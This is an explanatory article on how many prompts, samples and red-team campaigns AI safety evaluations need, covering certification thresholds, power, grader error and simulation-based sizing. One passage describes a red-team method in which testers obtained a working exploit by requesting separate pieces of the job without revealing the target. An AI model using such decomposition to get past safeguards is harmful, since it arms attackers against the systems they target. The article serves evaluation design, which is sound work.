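# Sizing AI safety evaluations by simulation: how many prompts, samples and red-team campaigns are enough

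## What a sample size calculation does, and what safety evaluations measure

A sample size calculation tells researchers, before a study begins, how many observations they need. Medical researchers do one for nearly every clinical trial. They state the size of the effect they want to detect and how often they are prepared to be wrong, then work out how many patients to recruit. AI developers face much the same problem when they test whether a model will help someone write malware or plan a fraud. They send the model harmful requests and count how often it complies, so they have to decide how many requests are enough.

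A textbook formula gives the sample size for a simple clinical trial. For complicated trials, statisticians often simulate the whole study and search for the smallest sample size at which it succeeds often enough. AI evaluations are complicated too, because many of the test prompts resemble one another, testers may want to stop early, one study may cover several kinds of harm, and some of the labels on the answers are wrong. Simulation is therefore an obvious candidate for sizing AI evaluations, though a language model differs from a group of patients in ways that affect the statistics.

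### A plain two-arm trial

In a simple drug trial, doctors give a new drug to a random half of the patients and the standard drug to the other half, then count how many patients in each half, or arm, relapse within a year. The researchers start from a null hypothesis, here that the new drug makes no difference to the relapse rate, and reject it only if the arms differ by more than chance would readily produce. They commit a type I error if a lucky draw of patients leads them to see a difference that isn't real, and a type II error if they miss a real one. Power is the chance that the trial detects a real effect of a stated size. In *Clinical Trial Simulation*, a tutorial for trial statisticians, Lee, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2026) give the customary levels as often 5% for the type I error rate and 80% or 90% for power.

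The number of patients depends on these levels and on the effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose 30% of patients relapse on the standard drug. With 80% power, and testing at 5% for a difference in either direction, the usual approximate formula gives 291 patients per arm to detect a fall to 20% and 1,248 to detect a fall to 25%. Detecting half the effect takes about four times as many patients, so much of the argument over any trial's size is about how small an effect still matters.

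Trials also produce confidence bounds. Suppose none of the 291 patients on the new drug suffers liver damage. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. The 95% upper confidence bound is 1.02%, because if the true rate were any higher than that, the chance of seeing no cases among 291 patients would be less than 5%. Across many studies, bounds computed this way will be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time.

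Researchers fix the sample size in advance partly to protect patients, since a trial that is too small exposes people to risk without answering the question. They also do it to control the error rates. The 5% error rate applies to one analysis at the planned size, so a team that checks the data every month and stops as soon as the drug looks good is more likely to be misled by chance. Lee and colleagues want decision rules settled at the design stage so that their effect on the error rates "can be well understood". Kaur (2026) recounts in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that early drug approvals relied on the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and that the disasters that followed, including thalidomide, led to the modern demand for adequately powered trials with plans recorded beforehand.

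Formulae exist for two-arm trials of fixed size with common kinds of outcome. They often do not exist for trials in which researchers can drop a treatment midway, add a new one or change the sample size. Lee and colleagues describe how to use simulation for these trials. A program generates artificial patients under stated assumptions, analyses them as the researchers would analyse real ones, and repeats this many times. The share of runs that give the right conclusion estimates the power.

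### From prompts to a failure rate

A misuse-rate evaluation begins with a set of test inputs, called prompts, such as a request for working ransomware. The evaluators send every prompt to the model and sample one or more answers, called generations. A grader, more often another AI model than a person, labels a generation as a failure if it gives the harmful help the evaluation tests for. The failure rate is the share of generations, over the stated set of prompts, that are failures. When the prompts are misuse requests, it is also the misuse rate. Someone then compares the rate with a threshold, or with an older model's rate, and makes a decision about release.

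Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), the safety document that accompanied their release, contains many such measurements. The two names refer to one underlying model with different safeguards. In the main test, Anthropic gave the model single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), 94.67% of the responses were harmless, a failure rate of 5.33%. With the instructions from Anthropic's own chat product, the failure rate was 0.47%. Changing the instructions changed the failure rate about eleven-fold, so it matters exactly which configuration a certificate covers.

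The measured rate also depends on the grader. Anthropic describes its grading on this test as deliberately conservative, and many of the answers it flagged on illegal drugs discouraged use but included procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have produced a lower rate from the same answers. In its GPT-5 system card (2025), OpenAI also uses language models to grade each answer against its policies.

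An evaluation can have many more generations than prompts. In its test of malicious coding requests, Anthropic ran 61 prompts ten times each, and Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time. A model that always complied with six of the prompts and refused the rest would have almost the same refusal rate as one that complied about one time in ten on every prompt. 610 answers to 61 prompts therefore carry less information about new requests than 610 answers to 610 prompts would.

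The sample size an evaluation needs also depends heavily on whether its result is meant to describe a particular set of prompts or a wider population of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations that the company picked because its existing models handled them badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". In its report AI 800-3 (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, asks evaluators to make clear which quantity they are estimating. The news site ExecutiveGov describes the choice as between performance on a fixed set of questions and performance across a broader population of similar ones. An evaluator who cares only about 300 particular prompts can run all of them, which leaves uncertainty only in the model's answers. But most safety claims are about a wider population, such as misuse requests in general,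 so the evaluator has to treat the 300 prompts as a sample, much as a trial treats its patients.

### Red-team exercises

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, defines red-teaming as probing AI systems for failures. Some exercises are highly structured, with assigned categories of attack and written scoring rules, while others give capable people a broad instruction to make the model misbehave. Organisers also have to choose between breadth and depth. The chapter contrasts fifty testers who each spend an hour across many kinds of attack with five experts who each spend ten hours on a single kind. The larger group covers more kinds of attack, but the experts are more likely to find one that defeats a robust model.

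All this differs from a misuse-rate evaluation because the attacker adapts. In one exercise in Anthropic's card, testers tried to get a working exploit (code that uses a security flaw to break into a system) by asking Claude Fable 5.1 for separate pieces of the job without revealing the target or the overall aim. They succeeded in four of ten sessions, but only with help from a second, less capable model. That result depends on the testers and their method as much as on the model, and it does not estimate a failure rate over any set of prompts.

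A campaign is one complete red-team attempt by a person, a team or an automated system, in which each step may depend on the one before. Kaur insists that the campaign is the unit to count. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the previous reply, has run one trial, and counting it as a hundred trials in the calculation would badly overstate the evidence.

### Certifying, comparing and looking for any failure at all

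How many tests are enough depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. To certify a model is to conclude that its failure rate lies below a stated threshold. In its election test, Anthropic gave a model 300 prompts that break the company's election rules. Without a system prompt, 99.67% of the answers were harmless, which corresponds to one failure, and the model's card gives a margin of error of 0.66 points. In the chat product, the score was 100% and the card gives no margin, but that result is uncertain too. If the 300 prompts count as independent draws from a wider population, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99% with no failures and 1.57% with one, so a single answer would decide whether the model met a 1% threshold.

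A comparison is the conclusion that two models, or two versions of one model, differ in failure rate. It has the same form as the drug trial, and it takes many prompts when failure rates are low. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model, and that AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, has a power of only 22.6% for the same task. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant (2026) that the model was "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" to its predecessor in all but two categories of disallowed content. Whether that is reassuring depends on the size of the test, because a small test will usually miss a real difference. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm, recommends equivalence tests in such cases, in which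 researchers have to show that the difference lies within limits they set beforehand.

Sometimes the evaluator only wants to know whether the model can be made to produce a certain output, such as a usable recipe for a nerve agent. One reproduced success almost settles that question. Kaur points out that even a long run of refusals is little evidence either way if the output is rare enough. A low failure rate is also compatible with an attacker succeeding. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a prompt on which a model fails 1% of the time, where an attacker who can sample 392 answers has a 98% chance of getting at least one failure. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports both refusal rates on a fixed set of hostile prompts and a score for adaptive attackers, which credits the model only if it withstands all *n* attempts. A model could do well on the fixed set and badly against the attackers, and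 both results would be correct.

### The false pass

In certification, the null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, meaning that its true failure rate is at or above the threshold. The evaluator rejects this hypothesis only if failures are rare enough in a large enough sample. A type I error is then a false pass, in which the evaluator certifies an unsafe model. Power is the chance that a safe enough model passes, and low power leads to delay and retesting.

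The most serious error in a safety evaluation is passing a dangerous model, and whether it counts as a false positive or a false negative depends on the null hypothesis. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* calls it a false negative, because the null hypothesis in its studies is that the model adds no danger, and therefore calls for at least 95% power. A developer who copied medicine's customary 5% false-positive rate and 80% power without checking which hypothesis was the null could end up accepting a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model.

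Even the 5% limit on the chance of a false pass is only a convention. Kaur shows how to derive a standard from how bad each error would be. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and failure rates of 1% and 0.5% initially seem equally likely, a run with no failures must shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of 100, which takes 915 prompts. A run of 299 prompts with no failures, enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5% at a 1% threshold, shifts those odds by a factor of only about 4.5.

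The 5% chance of a false pass also applies only to a single attempt. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 4.95% chance of completing 299 independent prompts without a failure. If the developer responds to each failed test by drawing 299 fresh prompts and trying again, up to five attempts in all, the chance of a false pass rises to 22%. The purpose of committing to the sample size and pass rule beforehand is to rule out these retries.

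### A developer with a 1% threshold

Suppose a developer wants to certify that a new model's failure rate in one misuse category, such as requests for help with ransomware, is below 1%. The developer accepts at most a 5% chance of a false pass, in which a model whose true rate is 1% or more passes the test. The developer believes the model's true rate is well below 1%, and wants at least an 80% chance of passing if it is 0.2%. In the simplest version, the prompts are independent draws from one large pool of such requests, the model answers each prompt once, and the grader makes no mistakes.

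The developer needs both a guess at the model's true failure rate, here 0.2%, and a decision about the highest tolerable rate, here 1%. A test of 299 prompts that allows no failures meets the limit on false passes. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.2% would pass it only 55% of the time, and one at 0.5%, also below the threshold, only 22%. The developer therefore needs a larger test that allows some failures.

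## What the standard formulae give, and what they assume

### The zero-failure rule

The 299-prompt test assumes that the prompts are independent. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, each answer is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* answers are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a true rate of 1%, the chance that 298 answers are all harmless is 5.004%, so 299 is the smallest number of prompts that keeps the chance of a false pass below 5%. Models with higher failure rates are even less likely to pass.

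The same expression gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For small rates this is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. Kaur applies the exact formula to the 520 prompts of AdvBench and gets a bound of 0.57%. A bound below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean results, a figure that also appears in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), where the events are false alarms from a detector of AI-written text. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a commentary on early clinical research, recommends the exact formula over the rule of three because the exact formula also works at other significance levels. A developer who accepts only a 1% chance of a false pass needs 459 clean prompts at the 1% threshold.

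Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can overstate the frequency of an unseen side effect. The bound depends only on the sample size, so thirty clean prompts in one language give a bound of 9.5% whether the model's true rate in that language is 5% or zero. The lower end of the interval doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it is always zero after a clean run, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

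### Allowing some failures

A test that tolerates a few failures has to be larger to give the same protection. If each of *n* independent prompts fails with probability *p*, the binomial distribution gives the chance of at most *c* failures as the sum, for *k* from 0 to *c*, of C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* prompts fail. For each *c*, the developer finds the smallest *n* at which a model with a 1% failure rate passes less than 5% of the time, then calculates how often safer models would pass.

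| Prompts | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 55% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 76% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 87% |
| 773 | 3 | 46% | 93% |

The developer in the running example wanted an 80% chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2%. The smallest test that gives this chance has 628 prompts and allows two failures. Adding prompts to the 473-prompt test without allowing another failure would make that test harder to pass.

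Two failures in 628 prompts is a rate of 0.32%, so a model's observed failure rate has to be well below the 1% threshold for it to be certified. The guess at the true rate therefore matters a lot. A model with a true rate of 0.5% is safe by the developer's own standard, but it will fail the 628-prompt test more often than not. Giving that model an 80% chance of passing takes 1,941 prompts, about three times as many, with up to 12 failures allowed.

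### Comparing two models

In a comparison, the quantity of interest is the difference between two observed failure rates. If each model answers *n* prompts, the variance of that difference is [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*. The usual formula treats the difference as normally distributed. Testing at a one-sided 5% level puts the cut-off for a significant result 1.645 standard errors above zero. For 80% power the true difference has to lie another 0.842 standard errors beyond the cut-off. Solving for *n* gives

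*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.004975 = 0.014875 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so *n* is the 3,679 prompts per model given earlier. That is nearly six times the size of the developer's certification test. Detecting a halving from 0.1% to 0.05% takes 37,065 prompts per model. Each tenfold drop in the failure rates multiplies the number of prompts needed to detect a halving by about ten.

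The formula assumes that each model gets its own sample of prompts. Developers usually send both models the same prompts, in which case the number of prompts needed depends on how often the two models' results on a prompt differ. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) estimates how many test questions are needed to show that a compressed model performs about as well as the original. MMLU, a general-knowledge test, needs almost three times as many as GPQA, a harder science test, because compression changes the results on far more MMLU questions. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, uses a formula of this kind by default and offers a simulation for cases where the two models' results are linked.

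### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

Kaur calculated the power of eight public test suites to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, taking only the number of prompts from each suite. For each suite, Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons, drawing both models' failure counts from binomial distributions and applying a one-sided test at the 5% level. Power was 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts), 18.7% for HarmBench (400), 22.6% for AdvBench (520) and 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100), the largest of the eight. At a failure rate of 8%, half the suites had enough power to detect a halving, as expected, since the formula requires only 433 prompts per model.

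These percentages describe sample sizes, and readers can learn little from them about the suites themselves. Kaur acknowledges that XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests, included to catch models that refuse too much, and that SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

The simulation was also hardly necessary. For the same four sizes, the two-proportion formula gives 15.9%, 20.5%, 23.9% and 59.2%, each within two percentage points of the simulated value. Kaur's program drew independent binomial counts, as the formula assumes, so the results could differ only because of simulation noise and the formula's normal approximation, which is inaccurate when failures are few. A model with a 0.5% failure rate, for example, produces an average of two failures in 400 prompts. The developer would learn much more from a simulation than from the formula only if the program dropped one of the formula's assumptions.

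The suites do better at certification. Seven of the eight have at least 299 prompts, enough for a clean run to certify a model at a 1% threshold. At 0.1% none is large enough. Kaur tabulates the chance that a model comes through with no failures at all, which is the chance of a false pass if the model's true rate equals the threshold and the test allows no failures:

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
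|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A developer can read the required size for a given threshold from the row. But the table doesn't show how often a safer model would have produced the same clean result, so it's hard to say how reassuring that result should be.

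### How much a clean result should change minds

Kaur's second criterion compares the two chances directly. At a true rate of 0.1%, 520 prompts come back clean 59% of the time, and at 0.05% they do so 77% of the time. The ratio is about 1.3, so a clean run should shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. Between 1% and 0.5% the same clean run shifts them by a factor of nearly 14. To shift the odds by a factor *K*, a clean run needs

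*n* = ln *K* / ln[(1 − *p*ₛ)/(1 − *p*ᵤ)]

prompts, where *p*ᵤ is the unacceptable rate and *p*ₛ the acceptable one. Kaur sets *K* at the cost of releasing an unsafe model relative to that of a needless delay, multiplied by the prior odds that the model is unsafe. The earlier example, with a cost ratio of 100 and even odds, needed 915 prompts for 1% against 0.5%. The requirement rises to 9,204 for 0.1% against 0.05%, and to 92,097 for 0.01% against 0.005%.

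This method is attractive because it makes the developer state the costs, but it also gives the developer two ways to shrink the test. A developer who starts with ten-to-one odds that the model is safe needs *K* = 10, which takes 458 prompts instead of 915. A developer who sets the acceptable rate at 0.2% rather than 0.5% needs 573, because a clean run distinguishes 1% from 0.2% more sharply than from 0.5%. Someone other than the developer should probably set the starting odds and the acceptable rate, or at least see them before the test.

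Under this method, a single failure can also count in a model's favour. If the rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, one failure in 520 prompts still favours the lower rate by a factor of about 7, because a 1% model would typically have failed about five times. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5. Kaur calculates that a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure only when the unacceptable rate is above about 0.13%.

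### The rate below which clean prompts are uninformative

The required *n* grows as the rates fall, so any limit on the number of prompts sets a lowest rate that the test can address. Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent prompts, and asks only that a clean result double the odds that the true rate is half the unacceptable rate rather than equal to it. A test can meet this standard only if the unacceptable rate is above about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000 answers. If the odds must shift by a factor of 100 (*K* = 100), the lowest rate rises to about one in 11,000.

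The result does not depend much on the choice of a halving. Even if the alternative were a model that never failed, the limit for a factor of two would fall only to about one in 144,000. The budget of 100,000 is easier to dispute. A large developer can afford to sample a million answers, but writing a million requests that aren't variations on one another would be much harder, and only independent requests count in the formula. The limit also depends on which failures the grader counts. Kaur notes that a stricter grader, one that also flags borderline answers, raises the measured rate and can bring a category back above the limit, but the developer would then be certifying the model against a broader kind of failure.

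Kaur does not claim that any category, such as help with biological weapons, lies below the limit, because nobody has measured the rates well enough. If one does, Kaur advises evaluators to stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other evidence. Adaptive red-team campaigns, counted one campaign at a time, could supply some of that evidence if they succeed much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones.

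### Assumptions that fail in practice

All these calculations treat the prompts as independent. But test authors often write prompts from templates, and paraphrases of one request tend to succeed or fail together, so the sample gives less information than the same number of independent prompts would. In an extreme case, the developer's 628 prompts would be 157 requests in four wordings each, and the model would always fail on all four wordings or none. Failures would then come in fours, so a model could pass only by having none. A model with a 1% failure rate would pass 21% of the time instead of 5%, and one with a 0.2% failure rate would pass 73% of the time instead of 87%.

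The binomial plans also assume that the developer fixes the sample size in advance. Suppose the developer instead checks the results after 299, 473 and 628 prompts, and certifies the model as soon as the failures so far satisfy the rule for that size. Each rule alone would pass a model with a 1% failure rate just under 5% of the time, but with three chances the model passes 9.3% of the time. *Two Conformal Constructions* notes that its own bound also requires a fixed sample size, and may fail if the test documents share authors or prompts.

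Evaluations usually cover more than one kind of misuse. If the developer requires a pass in each of ten categories, with a separate 628-prompt test for each, a model with a true rate of 0.2% in every category passes all ten only 24% of the time, assuming the results are independent. Comparing several models also involves many tests. Chandrahas tested the differences between all 36 pairs of nine models on a published leaderboard. After a correction for the number of tests, three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant, even though each model was scored on 14,042 questions.

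Grading errors can ruin a certification test because the failure rates being tested are so low. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 200, a model with a 0.2% failure rate appears to have a 0.7% rate, and its chance of passing the 628-prompt test drops from 87% to 19%. If a grader misses half of the real failures, a model with a 1% failure rate appears to have a 0.5% rate and passes 39% of the time. These problems can occur even when a grader agrees well with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that in comparisons with binary labels, higher agreement between an AI grader and people made false positives less common but did not eliminate them. Even with a perfect grader, the result covers only the kind of prompts that the developer sampled.

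The two-proportion formula also needs reasonably large counts of failures, as do the error bars in many AI evaluations. Those error bars extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, because averages of many independent results are approximately normal (the central limit theorem). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that when a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. In their simulations of 100-question evaluations, with true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the nominal 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time.

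That average overstates how well the method works for safety evaluations, where failure rates are close to zero. At a true failure rate of 1%, 37% of 100-prompt samples contain no failures and produce an interval of zero width, so the interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time. Arawjo simulated evaluations with pass rates between 2% and 98% and found average coverage of 69.1% with 15 items and 91.3% with 100. In the worst combination of rate and sample size, coverage was 16.6%. The bootstrap did no better in either study. It resamples the observed answers, so a sample with no failures again produces an interval of zero width.

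The error can determine whether a model is certified. In Anthropic's election test, the model failed on one of 300 prompts. Adding the published margin to the observed rate gives 0.99%, just under the developer's threshold, but the exact bound is 1.57%. A developer who certified models whenever a one-sided normal bound fell below 1% would accept one failure in 300, and would pass a model with a true failure rate of 1% in 20% of tests.

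Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a corrected version of the normal one, because the exact binomial interval is wider than necessary on average. Arawjo also chose Wilson, which covered the true rate 95.3% of the time on average and 90.8% in the worst case. The exact interval averaged 97.6% and never fell below 95%. For certification, the exact method seems the better choice because a limit on false passes has to hold at the threshold itself, which average coverage across many rates doesn't guarantee. A one-sided Wilson bound would certify a failure rate of at most 1% after 268 prompts with no failures, a result that a model with a true failure rate of 1% produces 6.8% of the time.

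Normal approximations can also lead researchers to plan studies that are too small. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) studied tests for whether a model saw benchmark questions during training. They used a normal-approximation formula to choose sample sizes for 80% power in nine combinations of model and text source, then measured the actual power, which ranged from 1% to 74%. They suspect that the samples were too small for the approximation and that the test they ran was stricter than the one the formula assumes, but they did not separate the two causes. They then chose sample sizes by simulating the test they would run, using data set aside for planning. This gave between 78.5% and 92% power in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, where the formula had prescribed 22 items and power was 1%, the simulation found no adequate sample size,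 so the procedure recommended no sample size.

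## Simulating the whole evaluation and searching for the sample size

Problems such as paraphrased prompts, grading errors and early looks at the results undermine the developer's 628-prompt binomial plan. Statisticians have a correction for each, but the corrections can't always be combined. A simulation doesn't need to combine them, because it imitates the evaluation with these problems included and counts how often the model passes.

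Haviari (2026), in *Adaptive Sample Size Simulations with R package adsasi*, observes that trial designers more often use simulation to check a sample size from an approximate formula than to find one. Finding a size by simulation requires a program that runs one artificial evaluation and a method for choosing which sizes to try.

### One artificial evaluation, repeated

Wilson, Hooper and colleagues, in *Efficient and flexible simulation-based sample size determination for clinical trials*, set out what the designer has to define before writing the program: the population, the way the study samples from it, and the analysis. In the running example, the population is the answers of a model that fails on 0.2% of ransomware requests, and the sampling and the pass rule are those of the binomial test. In pseudocode:

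```
function chance_of_passing(n, assumptions, runs):
    passes = 0
    repeat runs times:
        labels = draw n artificial graded answers under the assumptions
        if planned_analysis(labels) certifies the model:
            passes = passes + 1
    return passes / runs

for each candidate n:
    power      = chance_of_passing(n, true rate 0.2%, 10,000)
    false_pass = chance_of_passing(n, true rate 1%,  100,000)
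    keep n if power is at least 80% and false_pass is below 5%
```

With 628 prompts and a true failure rate of 0.2%, a run most often produces one failure, and the model passes. If a run produces three failures, the model fails. Over many runs, the share of passes settles near the exact power of 86.7%, or near 4.98% if the true failure rate is 1%.

The developer already knew both figures, so a program that can't reproduce them has a bug. The developer can then change the line that draws the answers to simulate the extreme paraphrase case, 157 requests in four wordings each, for which the exact figures are also known. After that, the developer can try assumptions for which nobody has an exact result, such as paraphrases that tend to fail together but don't always.

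The assumptions used to generate the artificial labels make up the data-generating model, and they can draw on real records instead of a standard distribution. Haviari drew artificial patients from the records of 17,389 people in a stroke trial, which preserved all the correlations between age, symptoms and treatment without having to specify them. A developer could resample the graded answers of an earlier model in the same way, but would still have to choose the size of the effect. Haviari assumed that three quarters of the apparent effect of one class of drugs in those records was real, while noting that a review of the evidence found no support for using those drugs in acute stroke.

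The program must run the same analysis that the developer will run on the real answers, and handle a breakdown in the same way. A model with a 0.2% failure rate produces no failures in 28% of tests with 628 prompts, which leaves an analysis that estimates its error bars from the observed failures with nothing to estimate them from. Haviari's package, adsasi, does not accept a missing result from a run, because silently counting it as a failed study could hide a serious programming error. The developer should decide beforehand what a broken analysis means (in certification, surely no certificate) and write that rule into the program and the plan.

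### How many runs

Power calculated by simulation is an estimate from a sample of runs. If the true power is *P* and the program makes *R* independent runs, the standard error of the estimate, called the Monte Carlo error, is √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*R*).

| Runs | Monte Carlo error at 80% power | Monte Carlo error at a 5% false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 0.69 points |
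| 10,000 | 0.40 points | 0.22 points |
| 100,000 | 0.13 points | 0.07 points |

With 1,000 runs, an estimate of 80% could easily come from a design with a true power of 78% or 82%. Haviari calculates that estimating a power of 90% to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 runs. The rate of false passes needs a more precise estimate because its limit is much lower. An error of half a point hardly matters for a power of 80%, but it is a tenth of a 5% limit. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline on trials whose design can change midway, suggests that estimating the type I error rate may take 100,000 or more runs per scenario, and accepts fewer for power.

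More runs reduce only the Monte Carlo error. If the developer assumed a failure rate of 0.2% and the model's true rate is 0.5%, a million runs will give a precise power estimate of 86.7%, but the real chance of passing will be 39%.

Noise is also a bigger problem when the program tries many designs, because some will look adequate by luck and a search for the smallest adequate design tends to pick those. Wilson and colleagues tested a method that simulated each trial design 100 times and kept the designs that appeared to have enough power. When it tried 1,000 designs, 63% of the resulting lists included at least one with too little power, even though the method demanded a margin for Monte Carlo error. The developer can guard against this with little extra computation by simulating the chosen design again with fresh random numbers. In another of their examples, a design with an estimated power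 of 96% after 100 runs had about 92% in a longer simulation.

### Searching for one number

The simplest search is to try a size, look at the power, and try another. Haviari quotes the documentation of a simulation package, which advises users to "guess and check". Bisection automates the guessing. The program starts with a range that should contain the answer, simulates the middle size, and discards the upper half of the range if that size gives enough power or the lower half if it doesn't.

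Bisection works well when the program can calculate power exactly, but a noisy estimate can make it permanently rule out the correct sample size. Suppose the middle size has a true power of 78% and the target is 80%. With 100 runs, the estimate will reach 80% or more over a third of the time, and the program will then discard every larger size, including the correct one.

Adsasi avoids all-or-nothing decisions by fitting a curve through every run so far. Rearranging the standard formulae, such as the one for comparing two models, to give power in terms of *n* yields

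power = Φ(*a* + *b*√*n*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *a* and *b* are constants. Statisticians call this a probit curve. The square root appears because the precision of a study grows with the square root of its size. Adsasi estimates the curve instead of deriving it, and forces *b* to be positive, so that the fitted power always rises with *n*.

The package first simulates 50 studies at sizes scattered from 4 up to a limit the user sets. It fits the curve, finds the size at which the curve crosses the target power, and calculates a standard error for the square root of that size. The next 50 studies all have sizes within one standard error of the estimate. The package repeats this process until there are 500 runs, after which each new batch is a tenth of the total so far. Most of the computing therefore goes into sizes close to the answer, and each run at 640 also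 helps estimate the power at 630.

Haviari checked the package on a two-arm trial whose sample size can also be calculated with a formula. The true difference between the arms was 0.2 standard deviations, the test was two-sided at the 5% level, and the target power was 90%. Adsasi returned 1,020 patients. The formula gives about 1,053, so the search came out 3% too low, but 1,020 patients still give 89.1% power. Haviari then repeated the search 1,000 times, with 2,000 runs each, and found that the true power of the recommended sizes varied about as much as Monte Carlo error alone would predict. A miss of this kind is therefore ordinary chance variation, and it reduces power very little when the problem is smooth.

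The program, Adsasi, can size a study for any definition of success that a designer can code. In one of Haviari's examples, a trial of five treatments succeeds if it finds some difference among them and correctly picks out the best two. Adsasi estimated that this trial would need 1,081 patients, compared with at least 6,730 for a conventional design powered to detect the difference between neighbouring treatments. Most of the reduction comes from the weaker definition of success, which doesn't require a statistically significant difference between the second-best and third-best treatments. An evaluator who only wants to rank several models by failure rate could reduce the sample size in the same way, but one who has to show that a new model is safer than its predecessor could not.

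### Searching for several numbers at once

The developer often has to choose more than one size for an evaluation, such as how many distinct requests to write, how many wordings to give each, and how many answers to sample per prompt. Different combinations can give the same total number of answers but very different statistical power.

*Sample size planning for complex study designs* (Zimmer, Henninger and Debelak, 2023) gives the example of researchers who want to compare two reading exercises and have to choose how many schools to include and how many pupils to test in each. Testing 22 pupils in each of 17 schools gives a power of about 95%, and so does testing 11 pupils in each of 21 schools, which takes 231 pupils instead of 374. If each school costs $200 and each set of exercise materials, which the schools can share, costs $100, the second design is also slightly cheaper, at $5,300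 against $5,600. For an AI developer, an extra answer costs much less than a new request, so the cheapest design might well use many answers per request.

Simulating every combination would be slow, so Wilson and colleagues use a statistical model of power. Their program first simulates a few designs spread over the whole range and fits a Gaussian process, a flexible surface based on the assumption that similar designs have similar power. The surface gives a predicted power for every untried design, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. The program then simulates the design that best combines a large saving with a good chance of meeting the power target, refits the surface and repeats. In one illustration, the best size so far was 260 patients per arm for a target power of 80%. The program simulated 190 next because the surface predicted a power of 84% there, with a standard deviation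 of 3.5 percentage points.

When a study needs to limit its use of two resources, the search returns a list of designs instead of a single best one. Wilson and colleagues applied it to a trial that recruits patients in clusters, such as the patients of one clinic. The recommended designs ranged from 834 participants in 68 clusters to 588 participants in 146, and the researchers could then decide whether participants or clusters were scarcer.

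Haviari criticises this method as computationally demanding. It uses 30% to 50% of the computing on the initial spread of designs, and Haviari expects most of that to be wasted unless the user already has a good idea of the answer. Wilson and colleagues had tested something close to this. They simulated 50 designs in total, gave 10, 20 or 30 of them to the initial spread, and scored how close the final list came to the best possible trade-offs. The average scores were 4,823, 4,824 and 4,761. If most of the initial effort were wasted, cutting it from 20 designs to 10 should have raised the score by freeing ten simulations for more useful designs, but the score barely changed. Using 30 lowered it by only 1.3%.

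The broader complaint about efficiency has more support. After testing 50 designs with 100 runs each, the program recommended 766 participants for a trial limited to 80 clusters, when 649 would have been enough. An 18% overshoot would be costly in a trial, though it erred on the side of too much power, and testing another 150 designs brought the recommendations closer to the best ones. The Gaussian process does model how design choices, sample size and power are related, although Haviari writes that the method does not do so explicitly. It does not assume that power usually rises with sample size, but Wilson and colleagues suggest adding that assumption.

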